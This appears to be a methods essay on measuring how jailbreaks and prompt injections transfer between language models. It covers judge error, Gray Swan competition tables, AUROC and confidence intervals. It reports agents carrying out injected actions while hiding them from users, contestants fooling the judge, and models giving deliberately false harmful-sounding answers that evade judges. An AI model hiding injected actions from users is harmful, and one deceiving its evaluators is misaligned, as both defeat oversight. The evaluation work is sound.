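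Even with 98.65% agreement, a low measured transfer rate may still be inaccurate. If all 27 disagreements were successes that the judge missed, about 1.9% of the responses it labeled failures would be real successes. If the judge made mistakes at that rate on a target with a measured transfer rate of 2%, the true rate would be about 3.9%, nearly double the measured rate. Ball and colleagues report one agreement figure for all four models together, so we can't tell whether the judge was equally reliable on each.

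### Answers that only sound harmful

Some models respond to a harmful request with an answer that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors or is harmless in practice, so a failed attack looks like a success. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some advanced models do this even when they have other options. These answers fooled every judge they tested that reads only the response.

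This is a particular problem for transfer studies because the behaviour varied unpredictably even between models of the same family, so a judge that works well on one target may fail on a close relative. More capable models were also better at it. A tester who tries an older model's attacks on a newer one could therefore measure a high transfer rate partly because the judge counted false answers as successes.

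Developers can also train models to behave this way. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer a useless decoy if an attack gets past their refusals. In one example, the model agrees to explain how to write hate mail and then recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four widely used judges marked this answer as harmful, but people did not. The training reduced Qwen3 8B's rate of usable harmful answers, and human readers often found its answers to attacks nonsensical. A judge that counts decoys as successful attacks would miss much of this improvement.

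Whether these answers count as false positives depends on the success criterion. In the "Coin Flip" audit, human labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could mark broken malicious code as harmful. A decoy may count as a success by that standard, so their labels can't show whether an attacker gets usable help.

False answers can fool people too. If a chatbot wrongly names the gardener as the murderer in a novel and describes the crime in convincing detail, only someone who knows the novel can tell that the answer is wrong. Requests with checkable answers, such as code that either runs or doesn't, avoid this problem. Panfilov and colleagues used such tasks to validate another method, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. It detected the false answers reliably, but outside testers of a commercial target can't use it because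 they don't have access to the model's internals.

### Checking the judge on each target

A judge's mistakes depend on the target, so the tester needs human labels for responses from each one. In the earlier example, this includes the second target, for which the judge counted 300 successes and 700 failures.

1. **Draw a random sample that includes judged failures.** The tester picks 100 of the judged successes and 100 of the judged failures at random.
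2. **Have people label it.** They see the original request and the response, along with a written criterion. It is best to hide the judge's verdict and the names of the model and the attack. Suppose they find that 60 of the judged successes and 3 of the judged failures are real successes.
3. **Estimate both error rates, with each group weighted by its full size.** Scaled up, the sample implies 180 real successes among the 300 and 21 among the 700. The TPR is 180/201, or 90%, and the FPR is 120/799, or 15%.
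4. **Correct the measured rate.** The formula gives 20%. So does simply adding 180 and 21, because the labels come from the same responses. The formula becomes necessary when the tester later applies these error rates to new responses from the same target.
5. **Carry the uncertainty through.** The tester redraws both the full set of verdicts and the labelled sample at random, with replacement, thousands of times and repeats the correction each time. The middle 95% of the results runs from roughly 16% to 24%. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes would run from about 27% to 33% and miss the true rate entirely.

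The weighting in the third step is easy to forget. In the raw sample, the judge marked 60 of the 63 real successes as successes, along with 40 of the 137 failures. Without weighting, these counts give a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 29%, and the formula then gives a true rate of about 1% instead of 20%.

Borrowed error rates are sometimes visibly wrong. When Maple and colleagues validated the MLCommons judge, it missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, the benchmark could never report an unsafe rate below 37.9%, yet its rate under attack was only about half that. The formula would turn that rate into a negative number. The validation responses were presumably harder to judge than those in the benchmark run. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's rates as precise. The benchmark's reference model is meant to offset part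 of the error, but they add that the errors may not cancel equally for every system.

Borrowing error rates can also reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The judge was much worse at recognising both correct and incorrect answers from Gemma than from Qwen. Although the task was not a jailbreak, the correction formula is the same.

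Using separate error rates did not fix that comparison either. For Gemma, the difference between TPR and FPR was only about 0.09. The correction divides by this difference, which greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates, and the interval for the gap between the models ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It starts from the success rate that people found in a random labelled sample, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on the sample. If the judge is nearly useless, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but still too large a gap. With a judge this poor, it is better to replace the judge or make a weaker claim than to keep trying corrections.

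Some recent papers report this kind of check. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives preliminary false positive and false negative rates for each target model, with uncertainty intervals, based on 600 human-labelled responses. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares four versions of an image-based attack. One person labelled 250 responses, including extra ones near the judge's threshold, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would have raised one version's success rate by 7.2 points and lowered another's by 3.4. The paper's main rankings would have stayed the same, but a gap of less than 10 points between those two versions could have disappeared or reversed.

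The number of labels a tester needs depends on the measured success rate. If people check 100 judged failures and find no real successes, up to about 3% of all judged failures could still be successes. For a target with 20 judged successes and 980 judged failures, that is up to 29 missed successes, more than the judge found. When the measured rate is low, testers should therefore label mostly judged failures.

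For an at-least-once rate, people have to check whole requests. They read the flagged responses to each request until they find a real success or have read them all, and they also check a sample of the requests with no flagged responses. People also need to label the source model's responses, because the judge's mistakes on them affect which attacks count as successes. Suppose 120 attacks are judged to have worked on the source, but 30 of those are false positives and none of the 30 works on the target. If 48 of the 120 work on the target, the conditional transfer rate is 40%. Without the false positives, it would be 48 of 90, or 53%.

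## Reading a table of source and target models

A study with one source and one target produces a single transfer rate. Researchers who test many models usually print a table with a row for each source and a column for each target. Suppose testers have collected 200 texts that each got one of three chatbots to give away the ending of a detective novel. Twenty worked on chatbot A, 80 on B and 100 on C. The testers then send every text once to each chatbot, including the one it first worked on.

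| Source of the attacks | Success on A | Success on B | Success on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20 attacks) | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| B (80 attacks) | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| C (100 attacks) | 2% | 30% | 60% |

A row shows how attacks from one source do on different targets, and a column shows how one target holds up against attacks from different sources. On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the source and the target are the same model. Those cells don't measure transfer. They show how often an attack works again on the model it has already defeated. (The other cells are conditional transfer rates, because the testers kept only attacks that had worked on the source.)

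Two large tables of this kind come from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that invites people to attack AI systems for prize money.

### The 2025 agent competition

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their own rules, in a contest sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to reveal other patients' records.

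The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, taking up to five for each combination of model and scenario. The maximum was 4,840, so nearly every combination supplied five attacks and the 22 models contributed almost equal numbers. They ran these attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one query, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With 10 queries, the share was close to 100% for most models, and with 100 queries, nearly all models broke the rules in nearly every scenario.

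The result at 100 queries is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, because the set contains only about 107 attacks per scenario. If each query used a different attack, 100 queries would use up almost all of them, including most of those that had already worked on the model being tested. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are better evidence. Neither model had been in the competition, so neither was a source of the attacks, and the attacks still worked on both.

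The highest rates in the table are on the diagonal, where the source and target are the same model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's contests, Zou puts the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15% to 50%. Attacks developed against the more robust models tended to work better on other models, and models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

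Some participants had fooled the judge instead of the agent. One was supposed to make an agent write in French, which its rules forbade, and got credit for making it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. A trick like this would probably transfer very well, because the judge stays the same when the target changes. The researchers used a stricter judge to choose the 4,700 attacks, which should have removed many such cases.

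### Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.5% and at 45%

A later Gray Swan competition covered only prompt injection and set a stricter criterion. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the attacker's action and show no sign of it in its final response to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four scenarios from a pilot round, attacks succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

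The researchers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each attack once on each of 15 models. The models were the original 13, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode off. Four of the models can't process images, so the researchers ran only 2,449 of the attacks on them. In this rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus.

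Gemini's 8.5% and 45% have different denominators. The 8.5% is a share of about 19,600 attempts, which include everything participants typed in, even first drafts and bad ideas. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and across all models they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. If only submissions were counted, the overall success rate would be 12.8% instead of 3.2%. The 45% is much higher because it is a share of attacks that had worked at least once on some model.

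The 8.5% therefore depends on how skilled and persistent the participants were, and the 45% depends on which attacks the researchers put in the set. Neither is the probability that an arbitrary injection found on the web will work. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked providers to turn off their filters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates for Opus on a different Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

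The ranking of the models changed too. Gemini was clearly the most vulnerable in the competition, but in the rerun more attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). One likely reason is that Gemini was especially weak in scenarios where the agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots (16.2% of attempts on it succeeded), and only 230 of the 2,679 attacks in the rerun came from such scenarios.

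### Column averages and the mix of sources

The 45% and the 2.5% are averages over whole columns. When a tester pools all the attacks, each source counts in proportion to the number of attacks it supplied:

column average = sum over sources of (share of attacks from that source) × (their success rate on the target)

For chatbot A this is 0.1 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 10%. Other ways of averaging the same cells give different results:

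| Method of averaging | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 attacks pooled | 10% | 46% | 66% |
| Pooled, without the target's own attacks | 6% | 37% | 72% |
| Each source counted equally | 21% | 53% | 70% |
| Each source counted equally, without the target's own attacks | 6% | 50% | 75% |

A's rate varies from 6% to 21% even though no response has changed. Leaving out each chatbot's own attacks lowers the rates for A and B but raises the rate for C, because attacks from A and B work better on C than C's own attacks do.

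In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, most of the attacks came from the weaker models, because people had found more that worked on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the source of 344 attacks and Opus of only 44, or 1.6% of the set. At least 44% of the attacks from Opus worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% of those from Qwen3 VL did, so how robust Sonnet looks depends heavily on the mix of sources. The 2025 competition largely avoided this problem by limiting each combination to five attacks, which nearly every combination reached.

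Dziemian and colleagues included each model's own attacks in its average. This makes little difference for Gemini. If 60% of its own attacks worked again, for instance, excluding them would lower its rate from 45% to 43%. The effect is large for Opus, whose 2.5% rate means about 67 successes. At least half of its own 44 attacks worked again, so they account for at least 22 of those successes. That is about a third of the successes from 1.6% of the attacks. Excluding them would lower Opus's rate to about 1.7% at most.

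Leaving out the target's own attacks gives a true transfer rate, but then each target faces a different set of attacks. In the chatbot example, B and C still face the 20 attacks from A, which are the strongest, but A does not. A tester who wants to rank targets can avoid both problems by using attacks made on models outside the comparison. Otherwise, printing the number of attacks in each row lets readers recalculate the average for a different mix.

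### The diagonal as a yardstick

When rerun, many attacks failed on the same model they had worked on in the competition. Many of Hughes and colleagues' prompts also failed when retested. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again, and rates were similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL.

The diagonal thus gives the retest rate to report beside any transfer rate. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports rates on both source and target for strings made on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Strings made for a single task worked 61.3% of the time on that model and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, so they kept about 40% of their effect. Strings made to work on many tasks at once worked less often on the small model (47.5%) but more often on the larger one (36.0%), so they kept about 76%. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of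 injections hidden in images, calls this ratio of target rate to source rate the retention rate.

Transfer to a near-copy of the source model can serve as another baseline. Chang and colleagues took prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten and checked how many also did so on a second model. When the two models differed only in the order of their safety training, 75% did. When the second model was pretrained on the same text with a new seed, 61% did. The new seed therefore accounts for a drop of only 14 points from the near-copy, although comparing 61% with 100% would suggest that 39% of reliable jailbreaks are specific to one model. Some of the near-copy's shortfall from 100% is sampling noise, because a prompt that works about nine times in ten can score above or below that cutoff by chance.

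### Do attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses?

The table by Dziemian and colleagues is strikingly asymmetric. The 44 attacks from Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL have a listed success rate of 0% on Opus, which after rounding means at most one success. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models often use simpler tricks.

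Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. This is true of someone who holds all 44 attacks, since many of them worked on each of the other models, but not of someone with a typical single attack. On the target where they succeeded least often, 56% of the attacks failed, so fewer than half can have worked on every model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government centre within NIST that contributed to the analysis, is more cautious. It reports that attacks on more robust models were especially likely to transfer to less robust ones, and doesn't attribute this to deeper weaknesses.

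Some asymmetry is simple arithmetic. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, ran the same 630 injections on six models, so nobody was choosing attacks to suit a particular model. Of the injections that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, only 26.0% worked on GPT-5. Both figures come from the same overlap. GPT-5 fell to 80 injections and DeepSeek-R1 to 273, and about 71 worked on both:

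71 / 80 = 88.8% and 71 / 273 = 26.0%

When every model faces the same attacks, the ratio between two opposite cells is the ratio between the two models' numbers of failures, so it adds no information about what kind of weakness the attacks exploit. The size of the overlap does give some information about that. If the two models had failed independently, about 35 injections would have worked on both, and the actual number is twice that. The doubling is the same in both directions. DeepSeek-R1 failed against 43% of all the injections and 88.8% of those that worked on GPT-5, while GPT-5 failed against 13% of all the injections and 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

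A model that is bad at ordinary tasks can have a row that looks like a robust model's. In the same study, injections that worked on Llama 4 Maverick transferred to other models 57% to 78% of the time, about as often as those that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Only 17% of the injections worked on Llama, but it also completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83% for Claude. Its attack success rate may therefore be low more because it is a weak agent than because it resists attacks.

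This arithmetic doesn't apply exactly to the Gray Swan table, because people wrote different attacks for each model, but a similar selection effect does. About one attempt in 200 succeeded on Opus, and about one in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose every attack had a single level of strength, every model had a single level of resistance, and all the attacks exploited the same weakness. Only the strongest attacks would succeed on Opus, and those would usually work on less resistant models too, while most attacks that worked on those models would fail on Opus. The table would have the same asymmetry, even though the attacks that succeeded on Opus exploited no deeper a weakness than the others.

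The rows also cover different scenarios. Attacks succeeded against Opus in about a third of the scenarios, which were presumably easier for attackers than the rest. These attacks may work well on other models partly because the scenarios are easy. The Opus row also contains few attacks, so each one changes a cell by about 2.3 percentage points.

Participants also reused attacks. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that people could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the transfer rates. If someone tried a template on Opus after it had broken five other models, the Opus row would contain an attack already known to work elsewhere. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. The same effect may have occurred in the 2025 competition. Its organisers added the model o3 late, when participants presumably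 already knew which attacks worked, and attacks from o3 were among those that transferred best.

Attacks made on stronger models don't always transfer better. In *The Trojan Example* (2025), jailbreaks made on more capable models such as GPT-4o worked poorly on the small Llama3-8B, in one case only 17% of the time. Jailbreaks made on Llama3-8B worked 93% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apparently, Llama3-8B didn't refuse the disguised requests but couldn't decode them, while the attacks that did work on it were simple enough to work on more capable models too. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the more familiar pattern among downloadable models, where the largest one resisted most templates made on the others.

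The Gray Swan table is good evidence that an attack from Opus is more likely than one from Qwen to work on an unfamiliar model, but weak evidence that the two exploit different kinds of weakness. Researchers could test this better with the competition data by comparing only scenarios in which both models were broken, and keeping one attack per template, assigned to the first model it broke. If attacks from Opus still did much better, scenario difficulty and template reuse could not explain the difference. Selection for strength still could, so the researchers would also have to show that attacks from Opus work differently from equally strong attacks made on other models.

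### Measuring strength on the source

In both competitions, an attack was included in a row if it had worked at least once. Angell and colleagues instead sent the same inputs to all their models and graded each input by its average score over ten responses on the source and its best score on the target. The judge scored responses from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request), and a best score of 0.5 or higher counted as a success. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

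They use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well strength on the source predicts success on the target. As a cut-off for strength falls from 1 to 0, the curve plots the share of the target's successes above the cut-off against the share of its failures above it. If strength is a good predictor, the successes pass the cut-off first and the area under the curve is close to 1. If strength is useless as a predictor, successes and failures pass at the same rate and the area is 0.5.

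The area is also the share of success–failure pairs in which the success was the stronger input on the source, with ties counted as half. Suppose five inputs have these results:

| Strength on the source | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | success |
| 0.7 | failure |
| 0.6 | success |
| 0.3 | failure |
| 0.1 | failure |

Two successes and three failures make six success-failure pairs. The success with strength 0.9 ranks above all three failures, and the one with strength 0.6 ranks above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

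This measure avoids several of the problems with the competition tables. Every row contains the same inputs, so no source can have an easier set of scenarios, and participants can't affect the result by reusing attacks. It also doesn't need a threshold for how often an input must work on the source to count as a success. But the AUROC can't be calculated if every input succeeds on the target or every one fails. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the AUROC to test a judge, had to leave it out for one data set for that reason. All the inputs could easily fail on a target as robust as Opus.

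Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, reducing their 380 scores to 190, so that they could compare the scores with the similarity between models, which has no direction. They measured similarity by checking how far two models' internal representations agreed on which of 10,000 harmless prompts were most alike. Scores ranged from low to high for dissimilar models but were never low for similar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Because of the averaging, we can't tell from these results whether strength on a robust model is a better predictor than strength on a weak one, and the argument about Opus depends on that comparison.

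An experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer and not just a sign of it. They trained three source models to imitate a target's answers to harmless prompts. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target, although the source had not been trained on the target's responses to harmful requests.

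The AUROC can be high even when attacks rarely succeed. If only 1% of the inputs work on the target but they are the strongest ones on the source, the AUROC will be close to 1, yet an attacker who sends inputs at random will fail 99% of the time. The AUROC can also be high because some requests are easy to jailbreak on every model, or because some jailbreak strategies hardly work on any. A tester can check for this by calculating the AUROC across strategies within each request, and then across requests within each strategy.

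## Error bars and fair comparisons

The two rates from the 200 detective novels, 60 of 200 and 48 of 120, would have come out somewhat differently with another 200 novels. A 95% confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. Wilson's formula is a good default for a proportion:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 24% to 37% for 60 of 200, and from 32% to 49% for 48 of 120. With only 50 requests, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the interval for an observed 32% runs from 21% to 46%.

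The better-known formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives nearly the same interval as Wilson's for 60 successes in 200, but it is inaccurate near zero, where many transfer rates lie. For 2 successes in 100, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%, while Wilson's gives 0.6% to 7.0%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the better-known 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often, while Wilson's stayed close to 95%.

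### What the interval covers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set. If that assumption holds, about 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the rate for the whole set. The interval then allows for chance in which requests the tester drew and in how the model responded.

Collecting more responses per request reduces only the second kind of chance. If the probability of success, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, collecting two responses per request instead of one cuts the variance of the measured rate by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. Extra responses can't cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more requests. In Miller's example, setting the temperature to 0 turns every p into 0 or 1. The total variance stays the same, and repeating requests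 can no longer reduce it.

The interval covers only random sampling error. Few lists of harmful requests are random samples, so it doesn't cover the effect of their writers' choices. It is also calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct, so the correction for judge error has to include its own uncertainty. And the 32% to 49% interval treats the 120 attacks that worked on the source model as fixed, although a slightly different set of attacks would have worked in a second run on that model.

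### Why 100 requests times 100 strings is not 10,000 trials

Suppose a tester tries each of 100 attack strings on each of 100 requests, and 3,000 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 30% plus or minus 0.9 points, which is far too narrow. If one request is so easy that every string works on it, its 100 successes mostly show the same thing, that the request is easy. The same problem arises with a string that works on nearly every request.

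Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses data of this shape, with films and the customers who rate them in place of requests and strings. For a full table with R requests and S strings,

variance of the rate = A/R + B/S + E/(R × S)

where A is the variance between requests, B is the variance between strings, and E is whatever remains. Only E gets the benefit of all 10,000 attempts. At a success rate of 30% the three add up to 0.21. If a quarter of that lies between requests, a quarter between strings and half in the remainder, the margin is 6.4 points instead of 0.9, so the 10,000 attempts are worth about 200 independent ones. Adding strings can't bring the margin below about 4.5 points, because the A/R term stays the same.

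How much of the variation really lies in particular requests and strings? The best evidence comes from Ball and colleagues, who made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four downloadable models. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 observations per model. They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of success = constant + effects of measured properties + adjustment for the request + adjustment for the suffix

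The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The adjustments, called random effects, account for unmeasured differences in how easy the requests are and how strong the suffixes are. The suffix adjustment has two parts, one for the individual suffix and one shared by all 100 suffixes made for the same request.

In one version, the only measured property was how similar the attacked request was to the one the suffix was made for. Similarity explained between 0% and 5% of the variation, depending on the model. With the random effects included, the regression explained 61% to 79%. Nearly everything it could explain therefore depended on which request and which suffix were involved. (R² in a logistic regression usually refers to the log-odds scale, so these percentages can't go straight into Owen's formula.)

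A second version used three measurements of the model's internal activity, including how far a suffix pushes that activity away from the model's usual refusal signal. These measurements explained 19% to 69% of the variation, and adding the random effects raised the total to 66% to 87%. The measurements therefore account for part of what makes some requests easy and some suffixes strong, but much of it is specific to the individual request or suffix.

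For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues had 9,900 observations in each direction. Even with that many observations, they found no significant effects from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2, probably because so few attacks succeeded.

### Resampling whole requests and whole attacks

A tester can get a reasonable interval without fitting a regression. Owen's method starts from a table with a row for each request and a column for each attack:

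1. Draw 100 rows at random with replacement, so that some requests appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 100 columns in the same way.
3. Calculate the success rate over the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. If a request came up twice and an attack three times, their shared result counts six times.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the rates.

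Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gets the variance exactly right for such a table, but this one is cautious and overstates it slightly. In the example above, it would give a margin of about 6.5 points, when the correct margin is 6.4. When the choice of requests and attacks hardly affects the results, it overstates the variance by more, up to about three times. With a third factor, such as several human judges, it can overstate the variance by up to about seven times, according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011).

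What to resample depends on the claim. If the claim is only about these 100 strings, the tester should keep all of them and resample the requests. If the strings are 20 variations on each of five templates, the tester should resample whole templates, keeping each one's variations together, though five templates are too few to support much of a claim about templates in general. In the novels example, each request has its own attack, so each pair is a single unit and the ordinary interval is fine.

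Ignoring such groups is a common mistake. When Miller adjusted for related questions on three public tests, the standard errors became 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases, and cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

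### Comparing two targets on the same attacks

Suppose the tester sends the same 200 attacks to a second target, which gives away 76 endings where the first gave away 60. The intervals are 32% to 45% for the second target and 24% to 37% for the first. Their overlap doesn't show that the 8-point difference is just noise. An interval for the difference that treats the two sets of results as unrelated runs from −1 to +17 points, but the results are related because both targets received the same attacks.

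But both targets faced the same attacks, so the tester can compare them attack by attack:

| | Worked on second target | Failed on second target |
|---|---|---|
| **Worked on first target** | 50 | 10 |
| **Failed on first target** | 26 | 114 |

The 164 attacks with the same result on both targets say nothing about which is weaker. Among the 36 on which they disagree, the second target gave way 26 times and the first 10 times. If the two were equally vulnerable, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how surprising the split is:

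(26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 7.1

If the targets were equally vulnerable, a value this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The paired interval for the difference is 2 to 14 points, so the second target does seem weaker.

When there are few disagreements, the tester can calculate the coin-toss probability directly. This exact version of the test tends to be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 26 to 10, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.011 and the mid-p version gives 0.008.

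Pairing helps because the same attacks tend to succeed on both targets, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference. Miller calls it a "free" gain in precision, but many papers don't use pairing. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) sent the same 200 prompts to four models and compared them with unpaired tests. It found no significant difference between GPT-OSS and Llama 3 (p = 0.67), but a paired test would have been a better check. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) also uses unpaired tests. By contrast, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used exact McNemar tests to compare two versions of each attack on the same 100 prompts, and gave Wilson intervals for the rates.

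McNemar's test still assumes that the pairs are independent, so for a full table of requests and strings, the tester should instead take the difference between the targets in each cell and resample rows and columns as before. Pairing also doesn't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one target than on the other.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the gain from pairing varies between pairs of models, so a single error bar per model can't be right for every comparison in a table. This is another reason to publish each attack's result separately.

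It's worth checking beforehand how small a difference the experiment could detect. Using Miller's formula, and assuming that p is evenly spread on both targets with a correlation of 0.5, 200 requests with one response each would detect a difference of about 13 points 80% of the time. Ten responses each would bring this down to about 7 points. (Miller's own example, with 198 requests, gives 7.5 because of a slip: the variance between requests should be 1/12, not 1/9.)

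### When no attack succeeds

Zero successes don't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution for a large n is

upper bound ≈ 3/n

For n = 100, this gives 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). A tester who saw 100 failures can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. Wilson's upper limit is slightly higher, at 3.7%, because it comes from a two-sided interval.

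The attempts must be independent here too. If 100 strings all fail on each of 100 requests, treating the 10,000 attempts as independent gives a bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, but the bound is closer to 3% if success depends mostly on the request. The same problem affects the Gray Swan competition table, in which at most one of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Even if none did, the bound would be 1.1%, and higher after allowing for reused attacks.

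### Rare failures

A bound of 3% is reassuring for some harms and useless for others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model gives harmful responses at some worrying rate p, or at an acceptable rate, taken here as half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by

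Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used list, has n = 520 entries. At that size, if p = 1%, Λ is 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of about 14. If p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so the clean result hardly changes the odds.

| Worrying rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts at that rate | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
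| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. At that limit, testing cannot even halve the odds for rates below about 1 in 70,000, so the developer needs some other kind of evidence. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, but it corrects mistakes in both directions. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response if the worrying rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if the rate is below that.

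These figures apply to a fixed list of prompts. A skilled attacker who adapts to the target can provide far more evidence per trial, but a whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, each based on the last answer. If such campaigns would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 failed fixed prompts would at a rate of 0.1%. If they would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that one. The tester therefore needs to know how often an attack works on acceptably safe models, which is harder to measure, as well as on vulnerable ones.

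Kaur also audited eight public test suites, with 250 to 2,100 items each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5% when the true harm rate is 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed when the rate is 0.1%. If one model's rate were 1% and another's 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference between 15% and 59% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The audit assumes these harm rates and uses only the size of each suite, so it doesn't rank their quality. One of the eight tests whether models refuse harmless requests and another is multiple-choice, so neither measures harmful responses to attacks.

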